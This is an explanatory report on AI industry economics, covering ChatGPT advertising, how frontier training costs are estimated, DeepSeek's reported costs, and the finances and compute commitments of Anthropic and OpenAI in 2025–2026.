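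Critics doubt that the rules will last. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), connects Altman's change of mind with internal forecasts of heavy losses. Zoë Hitzig, an economist and OpenAI researcher, resigned when the test began and explained why in a New York Times essay. She feared that OpenAI was building a business with strong incentives to override its rules later and use conversations in which people had confided things they would tell few others. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected the first advertisements to follow the rules.

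So far the evidence supports her only in part. OpenAI appears to have kept its promises about labels and placement for ten months, but it has added auctions, purchase tracking and custom audiences, which let advertisers target chosen groups of people. It also plans more "native" ways for businesses to interact with users. Keeping advertisements separate from answers would be much harder with such a feature than with a labelled box below the text.

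Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertising and to rely on subscriptions and business customers, according to Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*. Its first Super Bowl campaign mocked OpenAI's plans, as 杨 (2026) reports in *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*. The promise removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic also benefits from it. Much of its income comes from businesses, so it loses less by refusing advertisers than OpenAI would, and the campaign may attract people who dislike ads in ChatGPT. Forrester thinks Anthropic's position is probably temporary, since a company can attract users with an ad-free product and change its mind later, as Altman did.

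### Google and Meta

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had similar doubts. In their original paper on the search engine, they expected advertising-funded search engines to be inherently biased, according to Contrary Research. Google then built one of the world's largest advertising businesses by labelling advertisements and separating them from ordinary results, which is broadly what OpenAI is trying to do. In *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's success, but he doubts that the two cases are the same.

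One difference is that OpenAI has to compete with Google and Meta, which succeeded the first time. In 2024 Google took in about $265 billion from advertising and Meta about $161 billion, according to their annual reports. At 50 cents a month each, ChatGPT's free users would cost $6.6 billion a year, about 2.5 per cent of Google's figure and 4 per cent of Meta's. Either company could pay for a free chatbot on that scale out of existing profits. Both already have advertisers, sales staff and years of data on what makes people buy.

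If people ask a chatbot instead of searching, they may see fewer of the search advertisements that fund the rest of Google's business. Google has responded by putting advertisements into AI Mode, its conversational search. SE Ranking found them on 29 per cent of commercial queries there, slightly more often than in ChatGPT.

Because Google and Meta are already profitable, they can leave a chatbot free of advertisements for years, or wait for a better format, without asking investors for money. OpenAI has to show growth before its next round of funding, which makes it harder to turn down a profitable change to its rules. Existing profits do not make Google or Meta more careful with users, since both know very well how to make money from attention.

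## What it costs to train a frontier model

Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rarely publish what a new model costs to train, so outsiders estimate it from the amount of arithmetic a training run involves. A single run usually costs far less than the lab spends on research in a year.

### From operations to dollars

A training run is a very large number of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. To put a price on it, researchers work out how many hours of chip time the operations need and multiply by the price of an hour:

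cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

Chip speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Denain and Wu (2026) use this formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

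Take a run of 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia's H100, an older chip that companies still rent in large numbers. Its top speed at the usual precision is about 989 trillion operations a second. In mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual rental deals, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent:

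- 989 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour
- 10²⁶ ÷ (1.42 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 70 million chip-hours
- 70 million × $2.74 ≈ $192 million

A lab with 50,000 of these chips would finish the run in about two months. The result is sensitive to the assumptions, which the table changes one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| None | $192 million |
| Price of $3.53 an hour, the median advertised rate that October | $248 million |
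| Utilisation of 20 per cent | $385 million |
| Less precise arithmetic, which runs about 1.5 times as fast | $126 million |
| A fifth of the operations are reinforcement learning, at 10 per cent utilisation | $308 million |

The last row matters more than it used to because labs now do much more reinforcement learning. Writing out answers to be scored uses chips less efficiently than learning to predict text. In the example, reinforcement learning makes up a fifth of the operations but half of the chip-hours.

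Outsiders sometimes know more about the data centre than about the model, so they estimate the cost from the number of chips and the length of the training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Towards the middle of those ranges, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $350 million.

A lab that owns its chips has different costs from one that rents them. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates training costs in three ways. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $40 million to train, counting only electricity and the value the chips lost during training. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average across the models studied. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, although the owner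 could use it again.

### The research around the final run

All these figures cover only the final run, which produces the model the lab releases. The earlier work includes smaller-scale tests of ideas, failed runs, models that are never released, and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by other models).

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on compute in 2024:

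| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | about 0.5 |
| Other research and development | about 4.5 |
| Inference | 1.8 |

The totals come from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last months of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread some of its research costs over. Neither uncertainty is large enough to change the main result that final training runs took roughly a tenth of research compute.

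Cottier and colleagues had assumed a much smaller gap, with the total compute for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. They counted the work behind one model, whereas the OpenAI figure also includes basic research and preparation for later models. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, they estimated that pay for researchers and engineers, counting shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost, and energy only 2 to 6 per cent.

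Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Using those totals and estimates for the models the companies had released, Denain and Wu calculated that final training runs took 22.6 per cent of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The share at OpenAI was 9.6 per cent. MiniMax's share is uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train.

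Labs behind the frontier may need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to show whether it is generally true.

Comparable figures for a frontier lab in 2026 are not public. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed in November that labs regularly disclose how they divide their compute and let an independent auditor check. The nearest substitute is Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which finds that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. It also finds that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. If we guess that the split stayed even and that final training runs still took a tenth of the research half, those runs would cost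 $2.5 billion and the rest of research $22.5 billion.

A lab can spend more on research even as its final training runs get smaller. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was due to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Investors learned how much this distinction matters from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that published its V3 model in December 2024 with a training cost of under $6 million. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each active parameter and token:

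6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reported 2.79 million hours on H800 chips, which have the same top speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips. The total implies a utilisation of about a third, which is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately estimated 2.5 million hours from the model's size and data. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The run in the earlier example is about thirty times as large but costs about thirty-four times as much, because its higher assumed rent outweighs its slightly better utilisation.

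So the number was sound for what it covered. DeepSeek warned in its paper that the figure left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also excluded salaries. According to Heise's *DeepSeek*, the figure was probably only a small part of the total bill. If V3's final run took up the same share of research compute as final runs at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, DeepSeek would have spent roughly $25 million to $58 million on compute to develop the model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* says the lab relied on engineering that only three to five other labs had done well, so a newcomer could not have repeated the run just by renting the same chips.

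In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason through problems. The company later put the cost of that extra training at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model (Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*). The release led investors around the world to sell technology shares, fearing that cheap models would threaten Nvidia and other leading AI companies (CTV News). Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on January 27, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

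The fear about chips proved premature, as Nvidia's shares had recovered by the summer and OpenAI's compute budget kept growing. But V3 showed that a lab could come close to the leading models with a final training run costing a few million dollars. This is arguably worse for companies that sell access to models than for Nvidia, because a cheap rival limits what those companies can charge.

### How fast training gets cheaper

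Anthropic's figures suggest that frontier runs are also smaller than many people thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the company's chief science officer disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably fewer. At the rental price in the earlier example, the final run for each of these models would have cost less than about $200 million. Cottier and colleagues had projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

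Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that "most" allows for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He guesses that its next, larger model will need around 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would cost about $2.9 billion on rented H100s, though newer chips should make it cheaper. Anthropic's disclosure also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that Kaplan's charts include three internal models from August, September and November. The company has paid to train these models but cannot yet sell them.

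Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, meaning the methods used to design and train models, but he still considers compute essential for research. His colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of this research, even if training runs hardly grow (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). McCandlish also says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data.

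An outside estimate points the same way with much less certainty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests into a single scale of capability, so that they could compare 179 models that had taken different tests. They described each model's capability with a simple equation:

C = k · ln(F) + b

C is capability and F is the number of operations in training. The constant k says how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they looked at families of models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes, where only compute could explain most of the differences. It averaged 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of:

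e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a capability that costs $192 million to train today would cost $32 million next year and about $5 million the year after. But k differed greatly among the three families, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. The equation also assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large runs equally.

Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on the same scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, a little over half, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. That range is consistent with Kaplan's claim that algorithms contributed most of the gain, but also with compute contributing most of it. Anthropic has much better data on its own models, so its account deserves more weight for Claude than for the industry.

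### Why the bill keeps growing

If the cost of the same capability falls to a sixth of the previous year's every year, a lab that stopped making its models more capable could in principle become very profitable, as long as it kept its customers.

A lab's better algorithms also help its competitors, because ideas spread through publications, staff who change jobs and the models themselves. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If a lab stops improving its models, its customers may soon be able to run comparable ones at home.

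Paid use of large models rose by 79 per cent between October and November 2026, but spending rose by only 8 per cent because the average price fell by 39 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Part of that fall may reflect customers moving to cheaper models, since the average is weighted by use. For a lab, such a move has much the same effect as a price cut.

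The equation from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of what a lab needs to keep up with the frontier. A lab that never increases its training compute gains 0.3 units a year from better algorithms, while the frontier gains 0.55. After one year, the lab is more than five months behind. To keep up, it would have to use about 4.5 times as much compute in its training runs each year, although cheaper chips would offset part of the cost. Anthropic's small runs suggest that a lab with unusually good algorithms can keep up with less compute.

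But finding good algorithms takes experiments, which use most of the research compute, so a lab has to spend heavily beforehand to save on its final run. Some improvements also work much better in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. A lab gets the full benefit of such improvements only if it also does a larger training run.

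A lab with $192 million to spend could therefore match last year's capability for $32 million and keep the difference, or spend it all on a stronger model. Last year's capability is now worth much less to customers, so labs have mostly chosen the stronger model.

### When each model pays for itself

Altman and Amodei's argument that each model earns back its development cost depends on which costs they count. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent $1.8 billion on inference, leaving $1.9 billion. This was almost four times the $0.5 billion it spent on final training runs, but far less than the $5 billion it spent on all research compute. The comparison with all research compute is a little unfair to OpenAI, because much of that research was for models it had not yet sold.

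In a hypothetical case where the argument holds, a lab takes a year to develop each model and then sells it for a year. The gross profit from that year of sales is twice the model's full development cost, including experiments, failed runs and staff. Each new model costs three times as much to develop as the last, until costs stop growing in the fourth year.

| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
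|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit from the current model | 0 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Cost of developing the next model | −1 | −3 | −9 | −9 |
| Result for the year | −1 | −1 | −3 | 9 |

Every model doubles the money put into it, yet the lab loses money for three years. In general, let D be what the current model cost to develop, r the gross profit it earns for each dollar of that cost, and g the factor by which the next model costs more:

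result for the year = D × (r − g)

Here r is 2 and g is 3, so the lab makes a loss. Once g falls to 1, it makes a profit, provided r is above 1. The defence fails if r is below 1, because each model then loses money by itself and slower growth only makes the losses smaller.

r can fall below 1 if a model sells for too short a time. The lab's second model cost $3 billion. It brings in $1 billion a month and spends $500 million of that on inference, so it takes six months to earn back its cost. If a competitor overtakes it after four months and the customers leave, it will have earned $2 billion, and the lab will lose $1 billion on it.

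A price war can do the same damage more slowly. If the price falls by 39 per cent and use rises by 79 per cent, as in November, but each answer costs as much to produce as before, monthly gross profit drops to about $200 million. The model then needs 15 months to recover its cost, three months longer than it stays on sale. If the cost of an answer also falls by 39 per cent, gross profit rises to about $550 million and the model pays for itself slightly sooner than at the old price. The argument therefore still holds when prices fall, as long as the cost of inference falls at least as fast.

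Profits from earlier models offer limited protection, because each new model costs more than the last. The lab's first two models made a combined profit of $4 billion after development costs. If the third, which cost $9 billion, earns back only half of that, it loses $4.5 billion, more than the first two made together. By then the lab may also have committed to paying for a fourth model's compute.

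## What Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts show

In 2025 OpenAI's revenue was almost three times Anthropic's. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had overtaken it, with revenue of $17.0 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion. Anthropic nearly covered its costs that quarter, while OpenAI spent more than twice its revenue.

The evidence about Anthropic is much better than the evidence about OpenAI. On October 26, 2026, before listing its shares, Anthropic filed a prospectus (Form S-1), which describes its business and finances to investors. It added third-quarter results on November 2 and amended the prospectus again on November 10. The 2026 figures are unaudited, but investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. OpenAI is privately owned and publishes no accounts, so its figures come from leaked documents and people who have seen them.

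### The two companies side by side

Anthropic's 2025 figures come from a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, and Dina reports them in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 figures come from documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and TechSpot summarises in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's figures come from its filing, which Rijo quotes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). OpenAI's figures for that quarter come from press reports, which Dina collects in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) and *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026).

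| Billions of dollars | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 4.6 | 13.1 |
| Operating costs, 2025 | 12.7 | 34.0 |
| Operating loss, 2025 | 8.1 | 20.9 |
| Net loss, 2025 | 42 | nearly 39 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Operating costs, third quarter of 2026 | 17.5 | 23.5 |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | −10.9 |

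In 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 for every dollar of revenue, slightly more than OpenAI's $1.60. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's loss fell to 3 cents per dollar of revenue, and OpenAI's to $1.35. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was 3.7 times its revenue for all of 2025, while its costs were only 1.4 times its 2025 total.

OpenAI's largest cost in 2025 was research and development, at $19.2 billion, of which $10.6 billion went to Microsoft. It spent $7.5 billion on providing its services, leaving a gross margin of 43 per cent. It spent another $5.7 billion on sales and marketing. Sevilla and colleagues suspected that an earlier marketing figure included inference for free users. If the entire $5.7 billion went to that inference, the gross margin would be about zero.

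Anthropic has far fewer free users to support than OpenAI. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of running Anthropic's models for customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of revenue. The two companies may split compute costs between customer service and research differently, so Anthropic's total compute spending is a safer measure. That spending fell from $1.60 per dollar of revenue in 2025 to 58 cents per dollar in the third quarter of 2026.

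The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of cost. When OpenAI counts only its share, it would record $80 of revenue for the same sale. The loss is the same under both methods, but Anthropic's makes revenue look larger. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. If it subtracted a hypothetical 20 per cent fee from those sales, its third-quarter revenue would fall to about $15.3 billion, still well above OpenAI's.

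### How a rising valuation produced an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Most of it, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. The operating loss was only $693 million, on revenue of $16.3 billion.

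For example, investors lend Marlow, the invented company, $72 million and may exchange their notes for a million shares, worth $72 each at the time. A year later, new investors pay $216 a share. The noteholders' million shares would now be worth $216 million, and Marlow records the $144 million increase as a loss, although no cash has left the company. Marlow's success does cost its other shareholders something, because the noteholders can get their shares for a third of the current price.

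If Marlow's shares instead fell to $108, it would record a gain of $108 million rather than a charge, so the lower valuation would improve its net result. Once the holders exchange their notes for shares, the debt and the charges disappear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers Anthropic's notes already converted in practice.

The charge was about $34 billion in 2025 and $94 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The operating loss for those nine months, $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, is a much better measure of the business's performance.

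OpenAI's operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 is a better guide to its underlying business than its net loss of nearly $39 billion, which includes a large revaluation linked to its change into a for-profit company. TechSpot suggests that a loss of about $8 billion, which leaves out the revaluation, reflects the business better than the net loss does. The operating loss is a better guide than that figure too, because it never included the revaluation and so doesn't need adjusting.

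### A profit and a loss in the same quarter

Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter and an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent. Both figures are correct. The table's figures for revenue, compute, the donation charge and the operating loss come from the filing. The adjusted profit is 15 per cent of revenue, and the remaining figures are calculated by subtraction.

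| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −9.9 |
| Staff and other costs, without pay in shares | −4.6 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 2.5 |
| Matching employees' donations | −2.0 |
| Pay in shares | −1.1 |
| Operating loss | −0.6 |

The adjusted figure leaves out pay in shares and Anthropic's matching of its employees' charitable donations, neither of which used cash. The adjusted profit is therefore closer to what the company had available to pay its bills, while the operating loss is closer to the result for shareholders, because both costs dilute their stakes. Anthropic may spend less on matching donations in future, but it will presumably keep paying staff in shares.

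Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to those donations and to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term contracts. The compute helps explain why the adjusted margin fell from 19 per cent in the second quarter, as compute costs rose 77 per cent between the two quarters while revenue rose 47 per cent. It does not explain the gap between the two measures, because both include it as a cost.

Short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, according to the filing. If the long-term price were a third lower (a figure invented for illustration), Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion in the quarter and reported an operating profit of $1.1 billion. The company therefore has a good reason to sign long contracts, as long as it needs the capacity later.

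### Cash in hand

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. This figure excludes spending on equipment, so a positive number does not rule out cash burn. The exclusion will matter more as Anthropic builds its own dedicated infrastructure.

Anthropic's cash and short-term investments rose from $20.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $131.9 billion at the end of September, almost entirely because of new money from investors. Mowshowitz points out that the company has raised $141 billion in total and still has about $131 billion. The share listing in November added $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

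OpenAI has a similar amount but is spending it much faster. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 80 per cent above its earlier forecast. If all of the $130 billion is cash, it would last about three years at the expected rate, even without the funding round OpenAI is still trying to close.

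### How $518 billion became $900.9 billion

Reports of Anthropic's compute commitments range from under $500 billion to over $900 billion. Some of the difference is real growth, but much of it comes from counting different contracts. The October filing left the company's own total blank, so journalists and analysts added up the contracts themselves.

| Date in 2026 | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
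| September 29 | $518 billion | Six partners in the draft prospectus, including chip leases tied to Broadcom |
| October 26 | $475 billion | Cloud contracts only |
| October 26 | $637 billion | Apparently cloud contracts plus the Broadcom leases |
| October 26 to 28 | $750 billion to $800 billion | Cloud contracts plus a wider set of leases |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
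| November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same total, updated |

The $637 billion figure appears in The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, a page by an AI-assisted editorial staff. It is probably the sum of the $475 billion of cloud contracts that Kahn found and the $161 billion of Broadcom leases in the draft, which total $636 billion. Kahn reached $750 billion by adding chip leases, and Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion. The headline of Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a fifth total from the same filing.

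Anthropic's own totals are the best ones to use. They cover contracts signed by September 30 and some signed later, and almost all the money is for compute and infrastructure. Individual contracts were growing too. Anthropic's minimum payment to Google was $111.1 billion in the September draft, $114.5 billion on October 26 and $121.3 billion a week later.

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic also expects to use more of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The totals above exclude this cost, and adding it would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

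### What Anthropic can cancel

The draft lists $518 billion in commitments, and Anthropic either cannot cancel about 80 per cent of that or must pay it regardless of how much it uses. The commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft and the Broadcom leases add up to $414 billion, almost exactly that share. Most of the rest is capacity from xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, under agreements that Dina describes as easier to leave.

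The three large cloud contracts have different terms:

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |

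If Anthropic used only $100 billion worth of Google's computing by July 2033, it would still owe the other $21.3 billion. Amazon's contract has a similar clause. The Microsoft terms protect Anthropic if data centres are late, but not if it loses customers.

About half of the total is due after 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic must therefore pay an average of about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and December 2030. The average drops to $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045, though the company will surely have signed new contracts by then.

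### OpenAI's changing plans

In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's compute commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That total combined firm contracts with looser agreements, so it was not comparable with the table of obligations in a prospectus. Early in 2026 OpenAI gave investors a lower figure of about $600 billion by 2030. A July presentation apparently raised this to $856 billion, a figure Dina links to Financial Times reporting.

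These totals cover different lengths of time. The first comes to $175 billion a year. If the other two cover 2026 to 2030, they come to $120 billion and $171 billion a year. By this rough estimate, OpenAI cut its plans sharply and then restored almost all of the cut within months, and $856 billion looks much smaller than $1.4 trillion mainly because it covers fewer years.

In the July presentation, OpenAI also forecast that it would burn $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030. The latest forecasts for 2026 and 2027 add up to $85 billion. If the five-year total has not changed, OpenAI expects to burn another $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year.

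### The growth Anthropic needs

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion at an annual rate. Staff and other costs, excluding stock-based pay, took 27 cents of each dollar of revenue, leaving 73 cents for compute. The table compares the money available for compute with the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, assuming that compute's share of revenue stays the same and revenue grows at a steady rate.

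| Revenue growth a year | Revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 | Available for compute | Left after the commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $288 billion | $210 billion | −$241 billion |
| 20% | $445 billion | $325 billion | −$127 billion |
| 36% | $618 billion | $451 billion | About 0 |
| 50% | $810 billion | $591 billion | $140 billion |

Anthropic would thus need to grow by about 36 per cent a year to pay for these contracts out of revenue. If it grew by 20 per cent a year, the cash it held in September would just cover the shortfall. If it stopped growing, that cash and the money from its listing would still leave it about $28 billion short.

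These rates are low for a company whose revenue rose by 47 per cent in one quarter. But its growth is slowing quickly, down from 144 per cent in the previous quarter. The calculation also assumes that existing contracts provide all the compute Anthropic needs until 2031. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more, and every new contract raises the required growth rate.

Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said the company therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten. This is cautious only if the forecasts are sound, and growth is hard to forecast for a company that grew about twelvefold in a year.

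Analysts had feared that Anthropic would spend even more before 2031. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) cites Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, who valued the company at $1.42 trillion. He would lower his estimate to $1.27 trillion if Anthropic spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue did not keep pace. Anthropic's firm commitments for that period are about three-quarters of the $600 billion.

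### The growth OpenAI needs

OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and about $105 billion in 2027. The 2026 forecast is consistent with the quarters reported so far. Revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third. If revenue continued at the latest annualised rate of $50 billion, the fourth quarter would add $12.5 billion, for a total of $34.9 billion.

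The second number is much harder to reach. OpenAI's monthly revenue is now about $4.2 billion. If it grew at a steady rate from January, that rate would have to be 11 per cent a month for 2027 revenue to reach $105 billion. Annualised revenue would then be about $175 billion by December.

Revenue grew faster than that between the second and third quarters. But the annualised rate then stalled for two months, leaving it about 20 per cent below OpenAI's internal target, according to the Wall Street Journal report cited by Forlini. In September OpenAI had already told investors to expect nearly $20 billion less annualised revenue than it had indicated a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). The company declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the rate.

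Revenue of $105 billion and a burn of $40 billion imply that OpenAI plans to spend about $145 billion in 2027. If it spends that much whatever happens to revenue, the effect on its cash is severe:

| Revenue in 2027 | Cash burn | Runway from $130 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $105 billion, as forecast | $40 billion | 39 months |
| $70 billion, double 2026 | $75 billion | 21 months |
| $50 billion, the present rate | $95 billion | 16 months |

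If OpenAI's revenue only doubled in a year, its runway would shrink by nearly half. In practice OpenAI would cut some spending, but how much it could cut depends on how many of its commitments are firm.

The July presentation also implies a minimum for OpenAI's revenue in the later years, if both its totals cover 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the $278 billion cash burn from the $856 billion compute spending leaves $578 billion that revenue must cover, before OpenAI pays for staff or anything else. If 2026 and 2027 bring in $140 billion, including $105 billion in 2027, revenue must average at least $146 billion over the next three years. That requires growth of only about 18 per cent a year. But if revenue in 2027 is $70 billion, it would have to grow about 46 per cent a year.

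### Why selling to businesses changes the incentives

Anthropic earned $13.1 billion, about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, from businesses that pay according to use. OpenAI started with consumers but is moving the same way. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that businesses now provide most of its sales, and the company says its annualised business revenue doubled in the third quarter. If businesses account for a little over half of OpenAI's $50 billion annualised revenue, that doubling added roughly $12.5 billion a year.

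A metered contract, unlike a flat subscription, earns the provider more when customers use more, so the provider has a reason to make its models useful for longer and more demanding jobs. It also has a reason to let the models use more tokens than a job needs, since the customer pays for every token.

Business customers can limit that by comparing the cost of finished work. Suppose one model costs $4 per attempt at a programming task and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while another costs $3 and succeeds half the time. Each finished task costs $5 with the first model and $6 with the second, before counting the time employees spend finding the failures. The first model is the better buy, so its provider profits from the model's accuracy.

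The incentive is weaker where results are hard to measure, such as in strategy reports, and a product that flatters managers could sell there too. Employees' tastes also influence what their companies buy, particularly in software, where programmers often choose their own tools.

Charging by usage creates another conflict, because a lab also earns money from customers who break its rules. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The company loses that revenue when it enforces the policies, and a lab that is short of cash would find it harder to give up.

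### A few large customers who can leave

More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, and about 250 of them spent more than $10 million. But the five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue was even more concentrated in 2025, when two customers provided nearly a quarter.

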